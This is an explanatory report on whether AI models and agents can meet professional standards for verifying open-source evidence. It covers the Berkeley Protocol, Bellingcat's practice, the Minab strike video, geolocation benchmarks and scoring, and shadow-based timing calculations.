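# Can AI agents meet professional standards for verifying open-source evidence?

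## How open-source evidence is verified and what the standards require

Open-source investigation relies on publicly available material such as social media posts, satellite images and public records. Journalists, human rights organisations, UN commissions and war crimes prosecutors use it, often because they cannot reach the scene. Much of the work is verifying individual photos and videos. For each one, the investigator has to establish where the camera stood (geolocation), when it was recording (chronolocation), and who made the file, where it first appeared and how it has been altered since (provenance). Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can now attempt parts of this job, but a correct answer alone would not satisfy a court, an editor or a UN inquiry.

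### A strike video from Minab

On 8 March 2026 Mehr News, an Iranian state news agency, posted a seven-second video of a missile hitting a building in the town of Minab. A little over a week earlier, an attack there had killed around 175 students and staff at a girls' school. Mehr captioned the video as the moment of that strike, but according to GBH's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026), the missile hit what was probably a health clinic inside the same walled compound, and smoke was already rising from the part where the school stood.

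To find where a video was filmed, an investigator lists what the frame shows and looks for a spot on the map from which all of it would line up. Bellingcat, an open-source investigative group, located this clip first. NPR (2026) then verified the location and placed the camera in a housing development under construction across the street. The sign at the clinic entrance and numerous other details matched what reporters already knew of the compound. Not every clip shows a readable sign, but McDermott Rees and Koenig, two professors who train judges and police in this work, point out that a tree, a lamppost and a fence can be enough if their positions relative to each other match a satellite image. Military drone footage is even harder to locate. The guide Exposing the Invisible works through a Russian strike video and warns that such clips are often grainy and monochrome, with little or misleading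 information about when and where the strike took place.

The smoke indicates that the school was hit before the clinic, but not at what time. Shadows can help establish the time because their direction shifts with the sun. Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing* compared shadows in several Minab clips with simulated sun positions, and placed one clip between 10:30 and 11:30 and another between 13:30 and 14:30. A video of the smouldering school was from about the same time as the morning clip, which suggested that the school was hit before a later wave of strikes. Satellite images can narrow the range of possible times. Al Jazeera's *Iran girls school targeting likely deliberate* (2026) cited images in which the school was still intact at 10:23 local time, while Iranian sources said that the missile had struck by 10:45.

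The last step is to trace the video's origin. The investigator searches with frames from the video instead of words (a reverse image search) and follows reposts back to the oldest copy. The footage can't be newer than that copy, so whatever the Mehr clip shows happened on or before 8 March. Sometimes the date disproves a claim. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, looked into footage that people were sharing as a strike on Bahrain and found that it showed a building in Kyiv, which a Russian missile had hit on the night of 8–9 January 2026. One version of the post also included a second clip that did appear to come from Bahrain, so checking only that clip would have seemed to confirm the claim. Two days before Mehr's post, the investigator Trevor Ball (2026) had identified another school video as real, but from Aybek, hundreds of miles from Minab.

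The Kyiv and Aybek clips were both genuine recordings. McDermott Rees and Koenig report that the most common fault they see is misattribution, where real footage is presented with a false date or place. Software that detects AI-generated images would have correctly passed both clips and missed the misattribution.

### The Berkeley Protocol

The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, published by the UN Human Rights Office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley, is the main written standard for this work. The Berkeley center began bringing lawyers, technologists, journalists and activists together on the subject in 2009. The drafting involved more than 150 consultations with experts, with input from the prosecutor's office at the International Criminal Court. An advance version came out in 2020 and the final edition in 2022.

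The drafters wrote the Protocol because no universal standard existed. Mehandru and Koenig, in *ICTs, Social Media, & the Future of Human Rights*, describe how journalists had developed many of the new methods, while courts had raised their demands for verification and for proof of who had handled an item. The drafters tried to close that gap with requirements closer to those of the courts. They acknowledge that the requirements for method and documentation may be stricter than those traditionally used in journalism or advocacy. They chose not to recommend particular tools, because tools change, and instead described a six-phase process that investigators usually go through more than once.

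Online inquiry covers searching for new material and monitoring known accounts. The investigator starts from a written question, separates established facts from assumptions, and logs the search terms and search engines that led to anything relevant. The investigator does not have to record every result, because the drafters thought this would be a burden with little value as proof.

In a preliminary assessment, investigators decide whether to collect an item. They consider whether it looks relevant and reliable on its face, whether it is safe to download, what duties come with holding it, and whether it is likely to disappear soon. Graphic footage can be strong evidence of a crime, but it is also among the material platforms are most likely to take down, so investigators may have to collect a video well before they finish verifying it.

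To collect an item for use in court, an investigator must capture at least the web address, the page's source code and a dated image of the full page. Good practice is to also save the media file itself, its metadata (data stored with the file, such as the time and GPS position a camera records), surrounding comments, and a note of who collected the item and from which machine. It also includes recording a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file changes. To preserve the item, the investigator keeps an untouched copy separate from working copies and maintains the chain of custody, a record of who collected, held, copied or changed the item and when.

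Verification is the fifth phase, and investigative analysis follows it. During analysis, the investigator interprets the material, draws conclusions and notes the gaps that require more searching.

Verification itself has three parts in the Protocol, and investigators are to compare the results of all three for consistency:

- Source analysis concerns whoever posted or made the item: their posting history, their affiliations, whether they were plausibly in the country, how soon after the event they wrote. The drafters prefer the phrase "first copy found online" to "first copy online", because an earlier one may have been deleted or may have travelled by private message.
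- Technical analysis concerns the file: its metadata and any traces of editing. Platforms routinely strip metadata, and what survives can mislead. McDermott Rees and Koenig mention a video whose metadata held two different creation times, one of which turned out to be the moment somebody saved the file to a computer.
- Content analysis concerns what the picture shows. Geolocation and chronolocation belong here. So does checking that the item doesn't contradict itself, and so does corroboration, support from a second source that does not depend on the first.

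A 2014 video shows why one part of verification isn't enough on its own. The video, described in Alexa Koenig and Lindsay Freeman's Articles of War piece *Strengthening Atrocity Cases with Digital Open Source Investigations*, appeared to show a Syrian boy rescuing a girl under gunfire. Koenig and Freeman, who helped coordinate the Protocol, write that it went viral three months after it was first posted, once the uploaders had added the title "Syrian Hero Boy". A BBC reporter said her team could not confirm that it was filmed in Aleppo, but that it was "definitely" filmed in Syria. In fact, a Norwegian filmmaker had staged it in Malta, on an old set from the film *Gladiator*. The footage looked right, but McDermott Rees and Koenig note that the account had never posted anything like it before, at a time when people filming the war in Syria tended to post constantly. Many reporters who declined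 to run the video did so because they couldn't verify its source.

This is one case, and the people telling it have an interest in the standard it supports. The mistake is still instructive, because the BBC team was appropriately unsure about the city but overconfident about the country. As a remedy, Koenig and Freeman propose that investigators try to disprove their own conclusions. An investigator who believes a video shows Aleppo should try to prove that it doesn't and see how much doubt the attempt produces.

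The Protocol predates today's AI agents, but several of its clauses apply directly to them. Investigators may use automated tools if they understand them and if either the user or the developer can explain them in court. They should record the name and version of any automated monitoring tool and what they entered into it. Those who process data with algorithms, including deep learning, must be aware of the risk of bias. An annex lists questions to settle before adopting a tool, including who owns it, whether anyone has independently audited it, and where the data it collects will end up. Investigators can easily log a language model's version and inputs. Explaining the model in court is harder, because a developer can describe how the company trained it but usually can't say why it chose one street over another as the location.

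### What Bellingcat and newsrooms add

The Protocol defines geolocation as the identification or estimation of a location, so naming a city might count. Practitioners who publish on strikes apply a much stricter standard. They look for the spot where the camera stood and match the view from it, feature by feature, against satellite images or street-level photos. In Minab, anything less precise would have been useless, because the school and a damaged Revolutionary Guard building stood about 100 metres apart. An answer correct to within a kilometre would score very well in most tests of geolocation, but it would not establish which of the two a missile had hit.

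They also show their reasoning. Bellingcat describes its policy as "we share everything, including our methods" on the page for Macguire's November 2026 course, *Introduction to Geolocation, Satellite Imagery Techniques & Chronolocation*. A stranger can therefore open the same satellite image, look for the same wall and sign, and object if the match seems wrong. Readers trust this kind of work largely because others can check it, more than because of the reputation of whoever did the matching.

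The most detailed procedures come from a unit that Bellingcat ran with the Global Legal Action Network (GLAN), a group of lawyers, to investigate attacks in Ukraine for possible court cases. Bellingcat and GLAN's *Methodology for Online Open Source Investigations into Incidents Taking Place in Ukraine* (2022) turns the Protocol's principles into daily steps. Investigators kept a browser tool running that recorded every page they visited. They logged their searches, including small variations, and wrote down the reason for any that wasn't obvious. For each photo or video, they looked for the earliest online copy and credited whoever had posted it, even if they had found the item elsewhere. If a later copy was longer or sharper, they sent it for preservation too. They also had to pursue alternative explanations and collect material that might help a future defendant.

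Three of the unit's ten investigators were there to review their colleagues' work. The Protocol only recommends peer review, as a way to improve accuracy. In the Minab case, a different organisation did the second check, with NPR checking a location that Bellingcat had already found.

Bellingcat and GLAN refused to attach formal confidence grades or degrees of likelihood to findings. Investigators instead wrote "appears to be", "suggests" or "strongly indicates", and were to drop such hedges when a conclusion followed logically. For example, an event shown in a video posted on 12 March must have happened on or before that date. A model's figure, such as "85% confident", can't be used under this scheme until someone decides which phrase it corresponds to and shows that the figure is meaningful.

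The unit's lawyers and investigators acknowledged that their method assumes a budget for people to work through cases slowly, and may not suit an organisation that wants to get through a lot of data quickly. Speed at that scale is the main attraction of an AI agent. The unit closed in July 2025 with an updated methodology still to come, according to Bellingcat and GLAN's *The Justice & Accountability Unit*, so the 2022 text remains the fullest public version of its procedures.

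### Five requirements

These texts and practices overlap a good deal, and for judging an AI system's work they reduce to five requirements. A finding can meet or fail each requirement separately.

1. The finding is correct, and exact enough for the question. An hour-wide window from shadows was enough to separate two waves of strikes in Minab. It could not have put two explosions ten minutes apart in order.
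2. The investigator has traced the item to its original source, or at least to the first copy found online, and has said which of the two it is.
3. The record lets another person repeat the work. It includes the searches, the tools and their versions, the images compared, and the features that matched.
4. Someone has preserved the item in its original form and documented its custody from the moment of collection.
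5. The investigator has looked for errors, by testing rival explanations and getting a second person to review the work, and has stated what remains uncertain.

Strength on one of these requirements does not make up for weakness on another. A correct location with no record of how it was established is only a lead, and a flawless log does not correct a mistaken match, though it lets a reviewer find the error. The importance of each requirement also depends on who is using the evidence. An editor on deadline might run a story with a correct location, a traced source and an honest statement of doubt, and pay little attention to custody, whereas a prosecutor who cannot account for custody may be unable to use the exhibit.

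The first requirement is that investigators be "as truthful and precise as possible", avoid overstating their conclusions, and admit weaknesses in the data. The Protocol sets no maximum error rate and no distance in metres within which a geolocation counts as right. Nor does it set the burden of proof, which depends on whether the material is headed for a criminal trial, a civil suit or a truth commission. So if a model places nine photos out of ten correctly, the standard doesn't determine whether it passes. Any threshold is a judgement about how much harm a wrong answer would do and how likely somebody is to catch it. Getting one in ten wrong might be tolerable for sorting a thousand videos that people will check afterwards, but plainly not for a report that names the building a missile hit and that nobody will check.

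### A model answering once and an agent at work

In this field, "AI" can mean a vision-language model used on its own or an agent. In the simpler case, someone gives the model an image and a question, and it returns an answer. It may produce pages of reasoning first, but it works only from the image, the question and what it learned in training. An agent is a language model that chooses and uses tools, such as search or maps, over many steps to complete a task. It can run a reverse image search, open the oldest result, check a satellite view and, if the roofline doesn't match, try the next town.

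A model that sees one frame of the Minab clip might identify the location as Iran, or even as Minab if its training data included the news coverage. It cannot compare the clinic sign with a satellite image or find out when Mehr posted the video. An agent with the right tools could in principle do both, and could also save the page and record each step. A test of single answers therefore provides evidence about the first of the five requirements and the part of the fifth that concerns whether the model's stated doubts are honest. It provides no evidence about tracing, repeatable records or custody, because the model had no opportunity to do any of them.

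A model's accuracy without tools also doesn't reliably predict its accuracy with them. An agent that first guesses the wrong country may drop that guess when street-view images don't match. But searching can also lead an agent away from a correct guess. If an agent had searched for the Kyiv footage while people were sharing it as Bahrain, it would have found many pages repeating the false caption and could easily have counted them as corroboration.

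Longer investigations also give an agent more chances to make mistakes. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it finishes correctly in about 36% of cases (0.95 to the power of 20). Real agents notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the true figure depends heavily on how well they recover, which a test that stops at one answer does not measure.

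The trail of searches and page visits that an agent leaves is only partial progress on the third requirement. Search results change from day to day and posts disappear, so another person can't repeat the work from a list of queries unless the agent also captured what it saw at each step. Even a complete trail can omit what a reviewer needs most, which is a record of which features in the image matched which features on the map.

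Judging a model by an agent's score is just as risky, because a good score may be poor evidence of what the model itself can do. An agent asked today where the Minab clip comes from will probably give the right answer, since it can find the investigations published by Bellingcat and NPR and repeat them without verifying anything. A fair test of an agent needs footage whose location no one has yet published, or a way to block the pages that contain the answer. Even then, the score applies only to one model with one set of tools and one limit on time and money.

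## Tests of finding where a photo was taken

A photo with known coordinates makes a convenient test because anyone can measure how far an answer is from the true location. But it is hard to find photos that no model was trained on and no search engine can return. Postma and Ramalho (2026) solved this in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* by using 52 unpublished photos. Both work at Bellingcat, which has been testing AI models on geolocation for several years, and they chose harder photos than those in its earlier tests.

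The test covered Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and models from Mistral and Moonshot AI. It also covered two specialist tools, the commercial geolocation service GeoSeer and GeoCLIP, a model that predicts a location without generating text. Each had to give one set of coordinates per photo. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. Several models placed at least 10 of the 52 photos within a kilometre of the correct location, and the leading models placed more than half within 25 km.

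A circle with a radius of 25 km covers almost 2,000 square kilometres. With an answer that close, an investigator knows which city or valley to search but still has to search it. An answer within a kilometre leaves about three square kilometres, which one person can search on a satellite image in an afternoon. A model that placed exactly 10 photos within a kilometre failed to do so on the other 42, or about four in five. Postma and Ramalho conclude that no model was close to perfect at finding the exact spot and that people are still necessary. That seems right, since practitioners who publish on strikes want the place where the camera stood.

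A test with 52 photos can separate strong models from weak ones, but it can't rank the strong ones. If a model places 10 of the 52 within a kilometre, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is roughly 11% to 32%. Some models gave no answer for some photos. GeoSeer's fast mode refused four as unsuitable, Mistral's model refused one, Kimi (Moonshot's model) gave no coordinates for one, and Gemini 4 Argon kept timing out on one.

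All of those figures are for single answers. Bellingcat is also building skills and tools that general-purpose AI agents can use for geolocation, and Postma and Ramalho call the preliminary results promising.

### Bellingcat's earlier rounds

In 2023, chatbots were close to useless for finding where a photo was taken. For Bellingcat's *Can AI Chatbots Be Used for Geolocation?*, Dennis Kovtun gave photos to Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard and told them the city and the date. Bing placed a photo of Edmonton's city hall at a bridge that isn't in the picture. It located a street corner in Ottawa to within a few hundred metres, but the method it described was largely fictional. It listed camera settings for a file that contained none and cited a Flickr album that Kovtun couldn't find online or in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages.

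In June 2025, Bellingcat ran 500 tests with 25 of its staff's own holiday photos, from every continent. OpenAI's o4-mini-high now did best, but Google Lens, an ordinary image search tool, beat most of the language models. Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* repeated the exercise two months later with 20 of the photos, and Google's AI Mode came first.

GPT-5, which OpenAI had just released, did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, even in its slower "Thinking" and "Pro" modes. For a photo of a city street with skyscrapers behind it, o4-mini-high had named the correct street, while GPT-5 Thinking chose the wrong country. OpenAI had removed o4-mini-high from the ChatGPT menu, so an investigator who had relied on it in July could not have repeated the work in ChatGPT in late August.

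Results from Bellingcat's different rounds of tests aren't directly comparable. In 2025 it graded answers from 0 to 10 by how specific and accurate they were. In 2026 it used harder photos and measured how many kilometres each answer was from the correct location. The improvement since 2023 is still obvious, but the rate of progress can't be calculated from these results.

### How a score treats distance

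Many geolocation tests borrow their scoring from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players see a Google Street View scene and mark on a map where they think it is. GeoGuessr doesn't publish its formula. Haas and colleagues at Stanford reverse-engineered it in a 2024 study and arrived at roughly

score = 5000 × exp(−d / 1492.7)

where d is the error in kilometres. A perfect answer earns 5,000 points, and the score shrinks by the same proportion with each further kilometre. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, give a version in which the constant is a tenth of the diagonal of the game's world map, or about 1,491.7. The choice between the two never moves a score by much more than a point.

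| Error | GeoGuessr score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 km | 4,998 |
| 5 km | 4,983 |
| 50 km | 4,835 |
| 200 km | 4,373 |
| 500 km | 3,577 |
| 2,000 km | 1,309 |

An answer in the wrong city, 200 km away, still gets 87% of the points. A model that mistook the school in Minab for the damaged building 100 metres away would lose only a third of a point out of 5,000. This scoring suits a game played across the whole globe, but it is a poor measure of whether a model can do the work of an investigator, because it barely penalises most of the errors that would matter to one.

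Postma and Ramalho therefore added a second measure, which runs from 0 to 100 on a logarithmic scale. Cutting the error tenfold always earns the same number of points, so getting from 5 km to 500 metres counts as much as getting from 500 km to 50 km. Under the GeoGuessr formula, the first improvement earns 15 points and the second about 1,260. They kept both measures because a model can be good at finding the region but poor at the last few kilometres.

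Half of a model's guesses miss by less than its median distance error, and half miss by more. The median doesn't show how far off the worse half are, or how many guesses were close enough to use. For investigators, a count of photos located within a stated distance is usually more informative than an average or median error, provided that the distance is small.

### Anthropic's "superhuman" comparison

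Bellingcat ran the October round in reply to a claim from the month before. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) includes a test on 6,000 photos from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. The company took photos with precise GPS tags from a large public collection, removed those that nobody could locate, such as close-ups and drawings, and balanced the rest by continent. It hid the tags and gave the models no search, maps or other tools, so this too was a test of single answers.

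| Model | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |

All but Kimi K3 are Anthropic's own models. With 6,000 photos, chance would shift the figures in the right-hand column by only about a percentage point either way, so the ranking is much more reliable than Bellingcat's. Medians can hide differences between models. Sonnet 5's and Kimi K3's are a kilometre apart, yet Kimi K3 came within a kilometre of the right spot 1.7 times as often as Sonnet 5.

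Anthropic concluded that the best models were approaching superhuman ability at geolocating outdoor photos. The human data in that comparison come from Haas and colleagues, who had results from 458 GeoGuessr duels. The median error was 151 km for players in the Champion Division, the top 0.01%, 174 km for the next group, the Master Division, and 1,714 km for the Gold Division.

Anthropic acknowledges that it has no human results for its own photos. It also points out, fairly, that the models were at a disadvantage because they saw a single still frame, while the players could turn and move around the scene. But the models were shown Flickr photos and the players were shown Street View, and the Flickr photos may have been easier to place. People on Flickr often choose to photograph something recognisable, whereas a Street View car records whatever is beside the road.

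Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of photos. *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 placed 56.5% of photos within 25 km of their true location on one set, 39.4% on another and 34.6% on a third. Differences between the photos could easily explain some of the gap between 37 km and 151 km.

A bigger problem for judging verification skills is that the humans were GeoGuessr players, who compete on quick recognition. Even finalists at the game's world championship get one minute per round, according to Mao and colleagues. Players can't search for a shop name or compare a roofline with a satellite image, and an investigator would consider an answer that was 151 km off useless. Anthropic's result is good evidence that its best models recognise places at a glance about as well as any person, possibly better. Neither Anthropic's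 figures nor the GeoGuessr data show whether the models could match an investigator with maps and a free day.

Mao and colleagues come closer to a like-for-like comparison with players, and they tested agents. They took 42 rounds from the grand finals of the GeoGuessr World Cup in 2023 and 2024 and rebuilt the scenes offline. An agent could rotate the camera, zoom and walk from one panorama to the next for up to 40 steps before giving coordinates. The best of 23 models, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770. Converted back into distances through the formula, those averages correspond to errors of 207 km and 70 km. (They are not medians, so they can't be set beside Anthropic's 37 km.)

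Mao and colleagues call the human figure a reference point rather than a matched comparison. The players had a minute and a map to click on, while the agents had more time but had to state latitude and longitude from memory. The human figure also takes the better of two guesses in every round, which makes the humans look more accurate. Mao and colleagues did not test either Mythos model, so Anthropic's claim might hold on these scenes too.

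Their results also depend heavily on whether an agent answered. Across the 23 models, 45.7% of attempts at the championship rounds scored zero, mostly because the agent used up its steps without giving a location or said that it did not know. The instructions allowed "I do not know", but any guess scored more than zero, so Mao and colleagues treat abstaining as a failure to commit, though it is often the right result in an investigation. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3 abstained on many of the 80 extra locations that the researchers had picked themselves. On the rest, they averaged 4,324 and 4,419 points, more than the 4,221 of GPT-5.4, which answered every time. They may have answered the easier ones, but an investigator would want a tool to abstain on locations it is likely to get wrong.

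### A newsroom's test with ten photos

Anthropic's claim also prompted a test in China. For *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), The Paper (澎湃新闻) collected ten photos from its staff's phones, each from a different country, and removed the stored coordinates. Its fact-checkers gave the photos and the same prompt to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao, to DeepSeek with search on, to GeoSeer, and to Geo-Sleuth, an open-source agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol.

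ChatGPT's median error was 0.39 km and Geo-Sleuth's was 0.63 km. Each placed six photos within a kilometre and seven within 25 km. Gemini and DeepSeek had median errors of 259 km and 420 km, and each placed five photos within 25 km. Compared with the champions' 151 km, ChatGPT looks several hundred times more accurate than the best human players, and Gemini looks clearly less accurate.

Most of that contrast comes from the sample size. With ten photos, the median lies halfway between the fifth-best and sixth-best answers. Gemini and DeepSeek each had five good answers, so their medians depended on how far off the sixth was. One more answer within 25 km would have brought either median from hundreds of kilometres to less than 25. ChatGPT had six answers within a kilometre, so its other answers could have been on the wrong continent without changing its median.

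The ranking by total GeoGuessr score was different, with GeoSeer first and Doubao second. Their answers were mostly less precise than ChatGPT's, but their accuracy varied less across the ten photos. The best tool therefore depends on whether the user wants a precise answer most of the time or a roughly right one nearly all the time.

The Paper tested each photo once and warns that the results may be partly due to chance. A score of six out of ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%. The sample is enough to show that free consumer chatbots can sometimes locate photos that weren't on the web to within a few hundred metres, but it is too small to show which chatbot to use.

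The fact-checkers had also ranked the photos by difficulty beforehand, but the models' results didn't match that ranking. The fact-checkers rated a street scene beside the Hall of Justice in Los Angeles, with a legible bus stop sign, as the easiest. Gemini placed it in Japan, and the photo came seventh by combined score. A Spanish photo they had ranked in the middle came first, with every tool placing it within a kilometre of the correct location. Anyone who checks only the hard cases by hand may therefore miss a model's mistakes on photos that look easy to a person.

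### Photos and places the models already know

The Flickr photos in Anthropic's test have been public for years, often with captions and tags, so a model might have seen them in training and memorised the locations. Anthropic also tested its models on photos from after their training data ended and reports a similar distribution of results. This is reasonable evidence that memorisation did not produce the headline figures.

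Mao and colleagues also worried that models might have memorised the championship rounds, which millions of people could have watched online. They therefore compared results on those rounds with results on the 80 locations they had chosen themselves. The models' rankings on the two sets were almost identical (a correlation of 0.97), and 19 of the 23 models did better on the new locations, whereas memorisation would have made them do better on the championship rounds. Agents also couldn't look anything up, because the environment ran offline.

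Vendors' own figures deserve more suspicion. GeoSeer advertises that it places 67% of the photos in IM2GPS3K within a kilometre. IM2GPS3K is a set of about 3,000 photos that has been public since 2017. On the same set, Jiang and colleagues report 35.4% within two kilometres for GPT-5.5, the best result in their comparison. GeoSeer's figure is nearly twice as high, even though it counts only photos placed within half that distance. In The Paper's test, which used photos from private phones, GeoSeer placed far fewer photos within a kilometre than within 25 km. GeoSeer doesn't disclose its method in detail, so outsiders can't tell whether it is exceptionally good, was trained on the IM2GPS3K photos or looks them up.

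Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues avoided the problem in *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation* by using only images that aren't in any public dataset. They tested nine models, including five versions of Gemini, with several styles of prompt.

Even an unpublished photo can show a well-known place. When a tourist takes a new picture of a famous square, a model may already have been trained on pictures of the square from every side. Using that knowledge is legitimate, and human experts do it too, but it biases answers towards places that appear often online.

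Anthropic describes a test using a photo of the Stag's Head, a pub in Cape Town. Mythos 5 located it correctly. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 both focused on a better-known pub of the same name in New Zealand. Sonnet answered Wellington, and Opus, after some confused reasoning, answered Melbourne. Bellingcat's holiday photos included one of a beach hotel in Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Most of the older models got the country right but the town wrong, and many of them chose Scheveningen, a Dutch resort whose Ferris wheel stands on a pier. Only Google's AI Mode named Noordwijk, and the two GPT-5 versions answered France. Jiang and colleagues call this kind of error a perceptual shortcut, in which the model links one striking clue to a place it has encountered often.

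If that is how the errors arise, accuracy should be lower in places that people photograph less. *From Pixels to Places* (2025), which introduced the benchmark IMAGEO-Bench, aimed to measure such geographic bias because earlier benchmarks had largely neglected it and tended to reuse established datasets. Tests built on Street View are poorly suited to measuring it. Mao and colleagues' map of starting points has gaps across mainland China and much of Russia and Africa, where Google has little or no imagery. Balancing photos by continent, as Anthropic did, helps somewhat, but it still groups Cape Town with a village in South Sudan.

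Rural photos are also hard to locate, in their case because they contain fewer clues. The Paper's fact-checkers gave their highest difficulty rating to a roadside near Lake Turkana in Kenya. They also suspected that Geo-Sleuth, which relies on matching photos against map and street imagery, made mistakes on natural scenery because so many landscapes look alike. War crimes investigators regularly work on both kinds of place. A global average, drawn largely from places with good coverage and many photographers, probably overstates how well a model would do for them.

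### What search and map tools change

An agent can check its first guess, which might help it narrow a location from the right region to the right street. Jiang and colleagues tested this fairly directly by running the same model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, on its own and inside an agent they call GeoPAVE.

GeoPAVE first has the model propose up to three locations, each with a confidence figure and labels for any uncertainties, such as conflicting clues. Fixed rules then use the labels to select checks. The agent may examine the language and script on signs, search the web for similar scenes, or compare a candidate with databases of terrain, water and nearby businesses. Each result supports a candidate, counts against it or refines it, and a severe contradiction rules it out. The model then reassesses the candidates, and the program picks the remaining one with the highest score.

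| Photo set | Within 500 m, alone | Within 500 m, as agent | Within 25 km, alone | Within 25 km, as agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAVED | 14.9% | 16.9% | 54.7% | 60.0% |
| MAPBench-V2 | 11.1% | 13.8% | 45.1% | 63.2% |
| IM2GPS3K | 15.4% | 15.9% | 51.2% | 52.3% |

The tools helped on all three sets, but mainly with finding the right area. On MAPBench-V2, the share of photos placed within 25 km of the true location rose by 18 percentage points, while the share placed within 500 metres rose by fewer than three. On PAVED, a set of 2,524 street photos, the tools brought about 49 more photos within 500 metres, and the agent was still further off than that on five out of six. This is probably because the tools check things like script and terrain, which can rule out a country or a coastline but can't distinguish two neighbouring streets. To tell streets apart, investigators rely on matching a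 photo feature by feature against overhead images, which GeoPAVE's core checks don't include.

Jiang and colleagues built both the agent and PAVED, and they selected PAVED's photos for having usable clues, so results on it may overstate how well the agent works. The choice of underlying model can matter more than the tools. GPT-5.5 on its own placed 19.2% of IM2GPS3K photos within 500 metres, ahead of GeoPAVE, but only 5.3% of PAVED photos.

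More searching isn't reliably better either. The same comparison includes another agent, Thinking with Map. When it ran four times per photo instead of once, the share of PAVED photos it placed within 500 metres of the correct location rose from 3.7% to 9.1%. But the share of IM2GPS3K photos it placed within 25 km fell from 41.1% to 29.7%.

The Paper's fact-checkers found that searching can either help or mislead an agent. In a photo of the Chilean coast, ChatGPT noticed a pier and found a 2023 government decree that mentioned a pier, a promenade and a boathouse in one bay. Gemini started from the lens-shaped clouds, which form when strong, moist wind crosses mountains. The fact-checkers think searching is faster when the picture contains something man-made and distinctive. When it shows only a ridge and some vegetation, they prefer to study the image closely, because an agent that starts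 from a wrong guess can keep finding material that fits it.

A name on a sign can mislead a search too. In *OSINT Field Notes #14*, Strick (2026) describes photographing a coffee window in Kyiv with the café's name visible. Typing the name into Google Maps brought up another branch, near the Chornobyl Museum. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which had the photo as well as the name, all correctly chose Andriivskyi Descent, in a different part of the city. This was a single photo, and Strick already knew the answer, but the task resembles everyday verification more than locating a random stretch of road does.

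Agents can also move the camera, but they were weaker at this. In Mao and colleagues' tests, the four agents that were best at giving coordinates took about three steps or fewer per attempt, so they were mostly recognising the place from where they started. Other tasks required agents to find something out of view, such as the name of a shop around the corner or the number of objects along a street. The best agents got 35% of those right. GPT-5.4, which came third at locating the researchers' own 80 places, tied for 18th on these tasks. The researchers examined the failures of four models and found faulty reasoning about navigation in 60–80% of the failed attempts on every type of task, more often than errors in seeing or in using the tools. An agent would need this navigation skill to confirm a location by moving along the street in Street View and looking for a matching wall.

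## Tests of finding when a photo was taken

An investigator who knows where a camera stood can often use the sun to work out when it was recording, with school trigonometry and careful measurement. The main published tests of AI models don't cover this method. They give a model a photo and no tools, then ask for the hour, month or year, so they measure only single answers. Those answers are poor, particularly for the hour.

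### Dating a photo by its shadows

An upright object and its shadow form two sides of a right-angled triangle, so their lengths give the sun's elevation, which is its angle above the horizon:

tan(elevation) = object height / shadow length

Only the ratio matters. An investigator can measure both lengths in pixels and never learn how tall the object is. The elevation then leads to the time of day:

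sin(elevation) = sin(latitude) × sin(declination) + cos(latitude) × cos(declination) × cos(hour angle)

The declination is the latitude at which the sun passes directly overhead on a given date. It is zero at the equinoxes and reaches 23.4° north in June and 23.4° south in December. The hour angle is the angle the Earth turns between the moment of the photo and solar noon, when the sun is highest at the photo's location. The Earth turns 15° an hour, so dividing the hour angle by 15 gives the number of hours from solar noon.

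Suppose a photo taken at latitude 50° on an equinox shows a 2 m post with a 3 m shadow. The sun's elevation is 33.7°, the angle whose tangent is 2/3. Its declination is zero, so the first term disappears and cos(hour angle) = sin(33.7°) / cos(50°) = 0.863. The hour angle is therefore 30.3°, so the photo was taken about two hours before or after solar noon. Shadows point westwards in the morning and eastwards in the afternoon, so the shadow's direction shows which.

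If the investigator measures the shadow as 3.3 m instead of 3 m, the estimated time changes by about 24 minutes. Around midday, the same 10% error changes the estimate much more, because the post's shadow grows only from 2.38 m to 2.53 m in the first hour after solar noon. The shadow's direction is a better guide to the time then, because it swings by about 19° in that hour.

Investigators usually do the calculation with SunCalc, a website that shows the sun's position for any place, date and time. Bellingcat's *Suncalc* guide says the site is very accurate but the measurements people enter are often questionable. Bellingcat's *Unsure When a Video or Photo was Taken?* (2021) says that for a good measurement, the object and its shadow must be roughly at right angles to the camera, the ground must be level, and the lens must not distort the picture much. For a photo of a guard in Jerusalem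 that met all these conditions, the method gave 09:37, and the camera's clock had recorded 09:43. For a still from a video of an airstrike in Yemen, the method gave 16:14. The author recommends reporting a window in such cases, here 15 minutes either side.

Sometimes the object's height isn't visible, as in drone footage from overhead. DroneXL's *How to geolocate drone videos* (2022) describes an analyst who calculated the height of a telegraph pole in the footage from an older satellite image. The pole's shadow in that image was about 6.75 m long when the sun's elevation was 52.8°, so the pole is about 8.9 m tall. That height and the pole's shadow in the drone video together give the time.

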